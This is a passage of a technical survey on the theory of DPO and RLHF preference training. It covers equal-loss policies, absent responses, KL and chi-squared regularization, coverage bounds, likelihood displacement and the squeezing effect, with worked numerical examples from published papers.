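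The other weak point is (0, 0, 1). Both compared responses have zero probability there, so both log-ratios are minus infinity and their difference is undefined. The loss can only be defined as a limit, and that limit depends on how the policy approaches (0, 0, 1). Along (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε), with equal reference probabilities, the loss is log 2 however small ε becomes. Along (ε, ε², 1 − ε − ε²), y₁ becomes ever more likely relative to y₂, and the loss grows without bound because one of the two labels marks y₂ as preferred. A more careful example would replace (0, 0, 1) with something like (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), which has exactly the same loss as (0.499, 0.499, 0.002).

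With those corrections the example is sound, and it is better than the single-label case in one respect, because the minimum is finite and a policy can reach it. Oddly, the reference policy already minimizes the loss, since it has d = 0. Minimizing the loss therefore requires no change to the policy, and the bad policies are other policies with the same minimum loss.

### Pairs drawn from the original model

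Developers can respond to these examples by sampling both responses in each pair from the model they are about to train, so that the data cover what it writes, but this doesn't always help. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give a counterexample in *Preference learning made easy*. They judge a model by its win rate, the probability that a rater prefers its response to one from a fixed opponent, here the original model. They prove that win rate, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities, is the only measure that respects both the raters' preferences and how often the model produces each response.

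In one example, raters prefer y_a to y_b, and they strongly prefer both to y_c. The original model produces only y_a and y_b, with y_a more likely, so every preference pair compares these two. A trained policy that ranks y_a and y_b correctly can have a lower DPO loss than the original model and still produce y_c most of the time.

The example has no numbers, so we supply our own. Suppose the original model gives y_a, y_b and y_c probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, raters prefer y_a to y_b 60% of the time and either of them to y_c 99% of the time, and β = 1. With unlimited labels, the optimal gap between the log-ratios of y_a and y_b is log 1.5, which makes y_a 2.25 times as likely as y_b under the trained model.

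| Policy | y_a | y_b | y_c | DPO loss | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Trained policy 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.673 | 51% |
| Trained policy 2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.673 | 7% |

The second trained policy has a lower loss than the original model, but the original model's responses are preferred in 93% of comparisons between the two. The loss uses exact preference probabilities, so there is no sampling error.

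This example also gives the absent response a reference probability of zero, but the zero is harder to remove here because the pairs come from the original model. In the single-label example, the pair was given, so we could choose any reference policy. If the original model produced y_c 1% of the time, y_c would eventually appear in the pairs, raters would reject it, and with unlimited data the minimizing policy would be unique. A version of this example with a nonzero probability therefore has to assume limited data, which is realistic. At 1%, the chance that y_c appears in none of ten sampled pairs is about 82%, and for a hundred pairs it is about 13%. Sampling from the original model makes common responses likely to appear, but an individual long text usually has a probability far below 1%, so nearly all long texts remain absent.

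Zhang and Ranganath also give a case in which every response has nonzero probability and appears in the preference data. The original model gives y_a, y_b and y_c probabilities of (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with y_a beating y_b 90% of the time and y_b beating y_c 60% of the time. Each pair combines a response from the original model with one from the policy under evaluation. The policy (0.6, 0.07, 0.33) has a lower loss than (0.56, 0.43, 0.01), about 0.59 against 0.64, but it has a slightly lower win rate (0.69 against 0.70) and is slightly further from the original model (a reverse KL of 0.87 against 0.86).

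So a lower loss can go with a worse policy even when no response is absent, but the effect is much weaker. With a fixed set of pairs that covers all three responses in both directions, the minimum is unique, and the loss and the win rate can rank policies differently only for policies that have not reached it. When a response is absent, two policies that both have the lowest possible loss can have win rates as far apart as 51% and 7%. In either case, a developer can't rely on the loss to pick a model, and Zhang and Ranganath recommend comparing saved versions by another measure, such as win rate.

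### Does training find the bad policies?

The examples above are calculations of which policies have a low loss. The policies (0.1, 0, 0.9) and (0, 0, 1) did not come from training, and in the simplest setting, training would not produce either one.

In the repaired single-label example, if the policy is tabular with one softmax score per response, the loss depends only on the difference between the scores of y₁ and y₂. Plain gradient descent therefore raises the score of y₁, lowers the score of y₂ by the same amount and leaves the score of y₃ unchanged. By the time y₁ is 1,000 times as likely as y₂, the probability of y₃ has fallen from 1% to about 0.06%, and with further training the policy approaches (1, 0, 0). In the example with opposite labels, the gradients from the two labels cancel exactly at the reference policy for any network, so gradient descent on both labels together never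 leaves that policy.

Two theoretical papers reach similar conclusions. Kim and colleagues find that a gradient step makes no update at a response that never appears in the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that this holds even for good responses, since the loss provides no signal to raise an absent response's probability, no matter how much raters would have liked it. An absent response can still gain or lose probability indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and a neural network uses the same weights for all responses.

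Evidence that training can go wrong has to come from trained policies. Xu and colleagues trained a policy on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses. The policy was a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, that took the prompt's number as input and gave a probability distribution over the eight responses. The best response to each prompt was the response with the same number. They generated random preference pairs consistent with this rule, and left many responses out of the pairs for each prompt.

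DPO training made some of the uncovered responses more likely than they were under the reference policy. In the case that Xu and colleagues highlight, the probability of an unlabeled response rose from 0.11 to 0.23, which corresponds to an implicit reward of about 0.74β. They also trained a reward model on the same pairs, and it too assigned overly high rewards to some uncovered responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF, still reached the best policy, helped by its KL penalty.

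This result differs from the three-response table because an optimizer moved probability to an absent response. The effect is also much smaller than 0.9. One highlighted increase among 64 combinations of prompt and response shows that such gains can happen, but it is little evidence of how common they are. The test's design may have contributed to the increase. Every response was the right answer to one of the prompts, so training on that prompt raised the response's probability, and shared weights could have carried some of that increase over to prompts where the response was uncovered.

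Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, criticize the theoretical analysis by Xu and colleagues for considering only the endpoint of training and not the process leading to it. Their own test, also with a small neural network, had four prompts and ten responses. Four responses were each the best answer to one prompt, four served only as rejected responses, and two never appeared in the data, so they could not benefit from being the best answer to another prompt. At the start, each of the eight seen responses had a probability of 0.12, which left about 0.02 for each unseen one.

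Early in the 500 passes over the data, preferred responses became more likely and rejected ones less likely, as intended. Later, the preferred responses also became less likely, and the lost probability went to the unseen responses. Yan and colleagues then varied the starting probabilities, using 0.12 to imitate responses the model would write and 0.02 to imitate responses from another source. When both preferred and rejected responses started at 0.12, the unseen responses gained the least, and the best response peaked at a probability of about 0.6.

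This experiment answers the objection that bad solutions exist only in theory, using responses that were never rewarded for any prompt. The bad solutions appear late in training, which limits how much the experiment implies for language models. Yan and colleagues describe their test as a deliberate exaggeration because it reuses the same few pairs hundreds of times, while developers typically train a language model with DPO for a single pass. They suggest that the toy responses are more like tokens, which recur many times within one pass, than like whole texts.

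## Does the KL penalty or an explicit reward model settle the matter?

In the toy test by Xu and colleagues, DPO made some responses absent from the preference data more likely, while PPO reached the best policy with the help of its KL penalty. DPO's derivation starts from the same penalty, and the coefficient β remains in its loss, but β doesn't hold absent responses near their reference probabilities. An explicit reward model helps only if something limits its errors on those responses.

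### What β does in the finished loss

RLHF averages its KL penalty over the policy's own responses, so the penalty grows once the policy produces a response absent from the preference data much more often than the reference policy did. In DPO, β only multiplies the gap in log-ratio within each pair, so moving probability to an absent response while keeping those gaps the same does not change the loss at any β.

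The two policies in the four-response example have the same DPO loss, 0.562, but policy 1 leaves the absent response D at 10% while policy 2 raises it to 80%. Their reverse KL divergences are 0.08 and 1.41 nats, so with β = 1, the KL penalty in RLHF would subtract 1.33 more units of reward from policy 2 than from policy 1.

β does affect the compared responses when their labels conflict. If raters prefer A to B in three of four comparisons, the best-fitting gap in log-ratio is (log 3)/β, so training multiplies the odds of A against B by 3^(1/β). That factor is 3 at β = 1 and 59,049 at β = 0.1. A large β therefore keeps the odds within a pair close to their reference value, which is a real form of regularization, but it stops at the edge of the component.

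### When raters always agree

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified a case in which β loses even this influence, and Fisch and colleagues restate their argument. Suppose raters always prefer y₁ to y₂. The Bradley-Terry model can give a preference probability of 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of y₁ over y₂ by exp(gap/β). With an infinite gap, this factor is infinite for any finite β, so y₂ gets probability zero. When each pair has only a few labels, they are often unanimous by chance, which has the same effect.

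From their Proposition 1, Fisch and colleagues conclude that β affects how fast training approaches a degenerate policy, but not where it ends up. For a single pair, we can work out the speed. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the gap d in log-ratio follows

βd + e^(βd) = 1 + β²T,

where T is twice the step size times the number of steps. At T = 1, the gap is 0.44 for β = 1 and 0.05 for β = 0.1. By T = 10,000 the order has reversed, with gaps of 9.2 and 45.7. A larger β starts faster and then slows down sooner, but the gap never stops growing.

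Language models show a similar pattern. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o then compared its summaries with a baseline. The win rates below are averages over three runs.

| β | One pass over the data | Two passes | Four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55.8% | 50.3% | 38.0% |
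| 0.005 | 14.7% | 3.4% | 0.5% |

Quality falls with more training at both values of β, and much sooner at the smaller one. This fits the claim by Fisch and colleagues, although we can't tell from a win rate which responses gained the probability.

The argument about unanimous labels also applies to explicit reward models, since one trained to convergence on the same labels would need an infinite reward gap. Fisch and colleagues reply that a real reward model outputs finite numbers, so it never predicts a preference with complete certainty, and that developers can regularize it as much as they like. The first point is weaker than it looks, because a softmax policy also has finite implicit rewards at every step of DPO training. In practice, an explicit reward model has the advantage that developers can stop training it or regularize it separately, before any policy exploits it.

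### Does RLHF have fewer solutions than DPO?

Theorem 4.1 in Xu and colleagues is often cited as proof that RLHF avoids some of DPO's bad policies. It states that the policies RLHF can produce are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss. The proof has five steps:

1. Reward training finds a reward function r with the lowest possible Bradley-Terry loss on the preference data.
2. PPO finds the exact maximizer of the KL-penalized objective for r, which is π_ref exp(r/β)/Z.
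3. The implicit reward of that policy differs from r only by a constant for each prompt. It therefore has the same gap as r within every pair, and the policy's DPO loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss of r.
4. Every policy's implicit reward is itself a reward function, so no policy can have a DPO loss below the lowest Bradley-Terry loss. The RLHF policy therefore minimizes the DPO loss.
5. At least one other policy also minimizes the DPO loss, and RLHF can't produce it.

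Step 1 assumes that a best reward function exists, which is false when the labels are unanimous unless we allow infinite rewards. Step 2 assumes that PPO reaches the maximizer, but in practice it only gets close. Steps 3 and 4 are algebra. Step 5 depends entirely on the three-response example in which the absent response has a reference probability of zero.

When every reference probability is positive, the fifth step fails, and we can prove the opposite. Take any policy π that minimizes the DPO loss and gives every response a positive probability. Its implicit reward, r̂ = β log(π/π_ref), is finite for every response. The Bradley-Terry loss of r̂ equals the DPO loss of π, so it is the lowest possible, and reward training with an unrestricted reward function could return r̂. RLHF then multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β), which equals π/π_ref, and gets π back. Every such DPO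 minimizer is therefore also an RLHF solution, and the two sets are identical. Huang and colleagues generalize the last step by proving that, under KL and many other penalties, a policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward.

Policy 2 from the four-response example shows how this happens. A reward model that gives A, B, C and D rewards of −1.609, −2.708, −0.693 and 2.079 fits the four labels as well as any other. With β = 1, RLHF multiplies D's reference probability of 0.1 by e^2.079, or 8, and produces D 80% of the time. The KL penalty still applies in full, but it is outweighed by D's reward, which has no basis in the preference data.

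Even the case of zero reference probability depends on a convention. Huang and colleagues define the DPO objective so that any policy scores −∞ if it produces a response that the reference policy never produces. Under that definition, the policy that puts 90% of its probability on the absent response is one of the worst solutions, and the two sets are again the same.

If RLHF does better on absent responses, the reason has to be a zero reference probability, a restriction on the reward function, or an optimizer that doesn't reach the exact maximum. Language models give every response a nonzero probability, which rules out the first.

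The simplest restriction is to limit the size of rewards. If a developer clips every reward to between −1 and 1, then with β = 1, RLHF can still produce policy 1, whose implicit rewards span 1.10, but not policy 2, whose implicit rewards span 4.79. The protection weakens quickly as β falls. At β = 0.1, the same clipping allows the odds between two responses to change by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million.

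A reward model's structure can also restrict the rewards it can assign. In an example from *The Importance of Online Data*, rewards must be weighted sums of two features, and the features of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reward of y₂ is therefore halfway between the other two, so comparing y₁ with y₂ also determines y₃'s reward relative to theirs, although no pair contains y₃. (The paper states that y₃ gains probability in this example, but its weights of 10 and 1 make y₃ the worst response, so the statement holds only if we swap the weights.) But DPO benefits just as much if the policy has the same structure. Huang and colleagues note that when the allowed policies are exactly those that a class of reward functions generates, DPO amounts to fitting a reward model from that class and then applying the RLHF formula. A restriction therefore makes the two methods differ only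 if the explicit reward model has it and the implicit reward does not.

The optimizer may also protect RLHF. PPO starts at the reference policy and learns from its own samples. If an absent response has a probability of one in a billion, a million samples will almost certainly miss it, so even a hugely inflated reward for it has no direct effect. Xu and colleagues add that PPO can train on prompts without preference labels, and that the KL penalty applies to everything it generates there. We can't tell from their toy test which of these mechanisms mattered, because PPO used finite rewards, the KL penalty and its own samples together.

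### How much coverage does each method need?

*The Importance of Online Data* offers a more careful separation. It measures a policy by J(π), the KL-penalized objective of RLHF with the raters' true reward r\* in place of a learned one, and assumes that r\* is bounded. Both responses in each pair come from the reference policy. The paper then defines two conditions on how well that policy covers the others:

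- **Global coverage:** there is a constant C_glo such that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π, prompt x and response y.
- **Local coverage:** for each limit ε on the reverse KL divergence, there is a constant C_ε such that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_ε for every policy within that limit.

The paper proves that DPO and IPO need global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF with bounded rewards.

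The proof for DPO assumes that training went well on typical responses, meaning that the squared difference between the implicit reward and r\* is at most e on average over responses drawn from the reference policy. The argument avoids two weaknesses of Xu and colleagues' example, which requires unanimous raters and places no limit on the reward error.

Suppose the reference policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the best policy is (0.6, 0.4, 0). In the counterexample, the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are each too low by √e. This multiplies their probabilities by exp(−√e/β), and y₃ gets the rest. With e = 0.01 and β = 1, the policy becomes about (0.543, 0.362, 0.095). At β = 0.1, the same error gives y₃ 63% of the probability. Since the reference policy gives y₃ zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite in both cases and J is −∞. The paper proves the same for IPO, even when the policy minimizes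 the population loss exactly.

The −∞ comes entirely from the KL term, because r\* is bounded and so the average reward is too. If y₃ had a reference probability of one in a million, the KL divergence of the β = 1 policy would be only about 1.0 nats, and at 10⁻³⁰ it would be about 6.3. So the strict claim that global coverage is "necessary" again depends on y₃ having a reference probability of exactly zero.

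In an example from the paper's appendix, one response has a small but nonzero reference probability of 1/n⁴, and its implicit reward is too high by n. The average squared error is n²/n⁴ = 1/n², which vanishes as n grows. For n = 20, the response has a reference probability of 1 in 160,000 and the average squared error is 0.0025. But if β = 1 and all responses are actually equally good, the resulting policy produces this one 99.97% of the time. There is about a 99% chance that a thousand pairs drawn from the reference policy would not include the response, so the preference data would rarely reveal the mistake.

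When global coverage holds, the paper proves that the trained policy's J is below the best possible by at most a constant times C_glo √e. The proof uses the fact that a DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so only errors in that reward can make it fall short of the best J. The data limit these errors on responses from the reference policy, but switching to another policy can magnify them in proportion to C_glo.

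For RLHF, the paper assumes that the learned reward r̂ stays between −R′ and R′. The RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is the average of r̂/β under the RLHF policy minus log Z. Since log Z is at least the average of r̂/β under the reference policy (Jensen's inequality), the divergence is at most 2R′/β. Setting ε = 2R′/β, the bound becomes C_ε √e. The paper concedes that RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if the learned reward of y₃ could grow without limit, but calls this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. This agrees with the equivalence above, since the separation between RLHF and DPO comes from a limit on rewards that only RLHF has.

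C_glo is finite in a language model because every response has a positive probability. But if a policy can concentrate on any single response, C_glo is at least one divided by the smallest reference probability. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of twenty tokens, so at least one must have a reference probability of 10⁻⁹⁴ or less, which makes C_glo at least 10⁹⁴. The bound C_glo √e would then be useful only if e were below about 10⁻¹⁸⁸.

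DPO training can move a policy very far from the reference policy, and the paper's own experiments imply a lower bound on the constant for such policies. After DPO training on Reddit summaries of at most 53 tokens, the average reverse KL divergence was about 45 nats for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 69 nats for one with 2.8 billion. An average log-ratio of 45 means that at least one summary became at least 3 × 10¹⁹ times as likely as under the reference policy. For the larger model, the figure is nearly 10³⁰.

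Local coverage is not much better. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20 nats. A policy within that limit can give about 30% of its probability to a text that has probability 10⁻³⁰ under the reference policy, so C_ε is at least 3 × 10²⁹. *The Importance of Online Data* acknowledges that a bounded KL divergence allows exponentially large probability ratios, so it has to assume that C_ε is reasonably small.

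For an exact RLHF policy, the limit on rewards gives a tighter bound than the KL limit, because no response can become more than exp(2R′/β) times as likely. At β = 0.1 this is still 485 million. If all true rewards are −1 but the reward model gives +1 to the earlier response with a reference probability of 1 in 160,000, the exact RLHF policy produces that response 99.97% of the time, even with bounded rewards and the KL penalty. The policy's reverse KL divergence from the reference is only about 12 nats.

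### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Huang and colleagues make this weakness their main point. They argue that when the data cover only some responses, KL regularization can't prevent overoptimization for either DPO or RLHF, and they propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence,

D_χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ Σ_y π_ref(y|x) [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1]².

Apart from a constant, the chi-squared divergence here is half the average of π/π_ref over responses drawn from π. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it increases little when a very large ratio gets larger. Suppose a policy raises one response from a probability of one in a million to 10% and scales the others down proportionally. The KL divergence is about 1.1 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is about 5,000. If the response started at one in a billion, they would be about 1.7 nats and five million.

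The chi-squared divergence suits this problem because it tracks how wrong the reward model could be. The data limit the average squared error of reward differences under the reference policy. To get the average error under another policy, we reweight each response by π/π_ref. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds this error by the square root of the product of the average squared ratio and the average squared error, both taken under π_ref. The average squared ratio equals 1 + 2D_χ², so the penalty is large wherever the data leave room for a large error. This is a form of pessimism, which in offline reinforcement learning means valuing poorly covered choices at the low end of what the data allow.

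The two penalties also place very different limits on how much more likely a response can become. Huang and colleagues combine the chi-squared and KL penalties and show that no response can then become more than about 1 + R/β times as likely, where R is the range of the rewards. With KL alone, the limit is exp(R/β). For R = 2, which corresponds to clipping at −1 and 1, the limits are as follows.

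| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared and KL penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 21 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 41 |
| 0.005 | 5 × 10¹⁷³ | 401 |

Raising β would also tighten the KL limit, but the policy would learn less from an accurate reward model. Huang and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with four responses. A safe response has reference probability ½ and a true reward of ½. Two rare responses have reference probability 1/(2n) each, and one has reward 1 while the other has reward 0. The fourth response is common and has reward 0. The learner knows all of this except which rare response has reward 1.

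With n = 10 and ten pairs drawn from the reference policy, there is about a 12% chance that neither rare response appears. Both candidate reward functions then fit the data equally well, and reward training may pick the wrong one. We can calculate what each penalty does with either choice:

| Policy | Probability of the rare response rated best | True average reward if the reward model is wrong | True average reward if it is right |
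|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| KL, β = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Chi-squared and KL, β = 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

With β = 0.1, the KL penalty lets the policy put almost all its probability on a response absent from the data, and if that response is bad, the policy does far worse than the reference policy. Raising β to 0.5 prevents this but gives up about half of the possible reward when the response is good. The chi-squared penalty does better than KL with β = 0.5 in both cases, though only modestly at n = 10. Huang and colleagues prove that as n grows, the reward of a policy with the chi-squared penalty and a suitable β approaches the safe response's reward of ½, even with the wrong reward function. With KL and a β of at most 1/(2 log n), the shortfall doesn't shrink to zero, and in a more elaborate example this failure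 occurs for every β.

An explicit reward model makes no difference in this example. DPO and RLHF have the same two candidate reward functions and the same KL penalty, and they produce the same policy.

The chi-squared penalty holds back every rare response, including excellent ones. With R = 2 and β = 0.1, a perfect answer with a reference probability of one in a million can't rise above about 21 in a million. The limit also applies to each response separately, so if bad answers of one kind make up 5% of what the reference policy writes, each can become 21 times as likely, and together they can make up almost all of the trained policy's output. Huang and colleagues build the penalty into a DPO-style loss called χPO, but their guarantee assumes a limit on the difference in implicit reward between any two responses, including those that appear in no preference pair. They suggest enforcing this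 limit by clipping, but the clipping in their loss acts only on the pairs in the data.

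## Which of the equal-loss policies does training reach?

Many policies can have the same lowest DPO-style loss. Which one training reaches depends on its starting point, the reference policy, and on the path it takes from there by following the gradient of the loss. Researchers call an optimizer's tendency to reach some equal-loss solutions rather than others its implicit bias.

### One pair and a tabular policy

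In a tabular policy, as in the single-label example, a gradient step on one pair raises the preferred response's logit (its score before the softmax), lowers the rejected response's logit by the same amount, and leaves the other logits unchanged. In that example, the two compared responses started out equally likely, so the absent response could only lose probability.

The result is different if the reference policy favours the rejected response:

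| Logit shift | Preferred | Rejected | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.353 | 0.325 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.179 | 0.292 |
| 2 | 0.801 | 0.037 | 0.163 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The absent response's probability rises at first and then falls. Its log-probability changes at a rate proportional to π(y_l) − π(y_w), so it rises as long as the rejected response is more likely than the preferred one. It returns to 0.3 when those two have swapped probabilities, and approaches zero with more training. The existence of many policies with equal loss therefore doesn't by itself produce a bad policy.

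The gain can become permanent if training stops early or the loss has a finite target. IPO with β = 1 reaches its target gap at a logit shift of 0.5, so training ends at the second row of the table. The gain is larger when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. Starting from reference probabilities of (0.001, 0.9, 0.099), the absent response's probability rises to 0.62 before it falls, and IPO with β = 0.147 would stop at that peak.

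With more comparisons, training still reaches one particular policy. Every gradient step adds as much to some logits in a component as it subtracts from others, so the average logit of each component never changes. Only one of the minimizing policies keeps these averages at their starting values. In the four-response example, where raters preferred A to B three times out of four, that policy is (0.594, 0.149, 0.172, 0.086). This is close to policy 1, (0.56, 0.14, 0.20, 0.10), and far from policy 2, which produced D 80% of the time. Tabular training multiplies the probability of every absent response by the same factor, here 0.86, so it can't shift probability to D alone.

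Training can favour one absent response over another only if something besides the sum-to-one rule connects that response to the training pairs. In a language model, shared parameters provide this connection.

### Responses that the network represents alike

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses during preference training. It can't happen in a tabular policy trained on one pair, because the preferred response's probability rises at every step. To explain why it happens in language models, Razin and colleagues look at the network's final layer.

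The network turns the prompt and the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. It also has a vector W_z, the unembedding, for each token z, and the logit of z is the dot product W_z · h. The analysis treats h and the unembeddings as free parameters. If both responses are single tokens, a gradient step then has two effects, up to a common factor:

- The unembeddings change, which raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the rejected token's logit by ‖h‖², as in the tabular case.
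- The hidden embedding moves in the direction W_w − W_l, which changes the logit of every token z by W_z · (W_w − W_l).

The second effect also changes the logits of tokens that appear in no pair. Suppose each unembedding is a single number for how negative the token is: −2 for Yes, 2 for No and 3 for Never. In the training pair, No is preferred to Never. The difference W_w − W_l is −1, so the movement of h changes the logits by +2 for Yes, −2 for No and −3 for Never. If h = 1, the first effect adds 1 to No and subtracts 1 from Never, so the total changes are +2 for Yes, −1 for No and −4 for Never.

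The gap between No and Never grows by 3, which lowers the loss, but Yes gains the most. If the starting probabilities are 0.85 for No, 0.05 for Never and 0.10 for Yes, applying these changes once lowers No to 0.30 and raises Yes to 0.70. Never is a stronger negative than No, so moving away from Never also means moving toward Yes.

Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses.

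| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of No, but also yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
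| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

These are the largest falls at any point during training, averaged over ten prompts, so they don't describe the final policies. We also can't tell from the size of a fall whether it did harm. Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes", but the tokens that gained probability included lowercase "yes", which is just as good an answer. Razin and colleagues call such a shift benign, and they call a shift catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses.

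Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, training on many examples, or the supervised fine-tuning that comes first. However, displacement occurred in an eight-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt, and in models that skipped the fine-tuning. These factors may make it worse, but none of them is necessary.

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. Razin and colleagues summarize their influence in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H(y) is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the network predicts each token of y, the score is

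CHES = H(y_w) · H(y_l) − ‖H(y_w)‖².

A higher score means the network represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory then predicts a larger fall. The score is a simplification that sets all of the theory's varying coefficients, most of which are positive in practice, to 1.

To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Groups with higher scores consistently produced larger falls in the likelihood of preferred responses. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses became more likely, so DPO doesn't always cause displacement. A long rejected response also tends to raise the score, because nearly all dot products between hidden embeddings are positive.

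In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that a model should refuse. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model being trained and labeled refusals as preferred over other responses. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented this drop, which supports the similarity explanation. The experiment also shows a drawback of sampling both responses from the model being trained, which is that they are often alike.

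Training on one prompt can also shift probability toward its preferred response on other prompts. Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token responses when the prompts' hidden embeddings have a positive dot product, which was true of every prompt pair they checked in one part of their dataset. This may be how the absent response gained probability in the toy test by Xu and colleagues.

### The squeezing effect

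Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, look instead at the part of the gradient that lowers the rejected response. They break each change in log-probability into three factors: the push from the loss, how much training on one text affects the logits of another, and the conversion from logits to log-probabilities. The second factor explains why training an image classifier on a handwritten 4 also makes it somewhat more likely to label a 9 as a 4.

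In a softmax over single tokens, a gradient step that only lowers log π(y_l) reduces the rejected token's logit in proportion to 1 − π(y_l). It raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely of these gets the largest increase and becomes more probable relative to the rest. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and prove that the most likely token other than the rejected one always gains probability.

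Here is one large step from a policy with four possible tokens, first with only the downward push and then with the whole DPO gradient:

| | Most likely | Preferred | Another | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Lowering the rejected token only | 0.823 | 0.064 | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| Full DPO step | 0.614 | 0.238 | 0.132 | 0.016 |

In the second row, the rejected token loses only about 0.04, but the most likely token gains 0.12. The other 0.08 or so comes from the remaining two tokens, including the preferred one. Ren and Sutherland find that the effect is strongest when the policy already concentrates on a few tokens and the rejected token is unlikely. This often happens when the training pairs come from people or another model, so Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing when the responses come from the model itself.

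DPO does little to weaken the push on an unlikely response. Its gradient has the weight β(1 − a), where a is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the rater's choice. Implicit rewards measure change from the reference policy, so a is ½ for every pair at the start of training, even if the reference policy almost never writes the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, likewise attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses whose gradient this weight doesn't shrink enough.

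The last row of the table shows a serious problem with squeezing as an explanation for displacement. Raising the preferred token lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, which exactly cancels the boosts those tokens get from lowering the rejected token. This leaves the tabular update, in which the preferred token always gains probability. Razin and colleagues prove this for the linear model that Ren and Sutherland analyze, with one pair and a fixed hidden embedding. They conclude that understanding displacement requires tracking how the hidden embeddings change.

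But the pushes cancel only when they act on the same logits, and in longer texts they often don't. Once the two responses diverge, the rejected response has prefixes that the preferred one doesn't share, and there the gradient only pushes down. Squeezing then favours texts that begin like the rejected response and continue with the most likely next token. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated with both pushes and whole sequences. It may apply more directly outside DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that negative gradients are also common in machine unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain content.

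### Pairs that differ by only a few words

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a cause that is easier to check. According to Razin and colleagues, the paper showed in controlled settings that displacement can occur when the responses have a small edit distance, meaning that a few changes turn one into the other.

This can happen, for example, when two solutions to a problem are identical except for one wrong number in the middle. The tokens before the number have the same probabilities in both solutions, so they cancel in the loss. The tokens after it are the same but follow different prefixes. The loss pushes them up after the correct number and down after the wrong one, and each push is proportional to one minus the token's current probability.

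If the correct next token has a probability of 0.95 after the correct number and 0.60 after the wrong one, the upward push on its logit is 0.05 and the downward push is 0.40. If the network represents the two prefixes almost alike, both pushes act on nearly the same logit, so the token becomes less likely after both prefixes. The tokens that gain probability are those to which the model assigns a higher probability after the wrong number than after the correct one.

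This mechanism doesn't seem to explain displacement in general data. When Razin and colleagues grouped UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance instead of CHES score, the preferred responses became more likely in almost every group, and the few decreases were small. Two texts can share few words and still have similar representations, as "No" and "Never" do.

Fisch and colleagues analyze a similar problem through the end of training, using a much simpler policy. Their bag-of-words policy has one logit per word, ignores word order and context, and starts with every word equally likely. Gradient descent on one preference pair changes each word's logit in proportion to Δ, the word's count in the preferred response minus its count in the rejected one.

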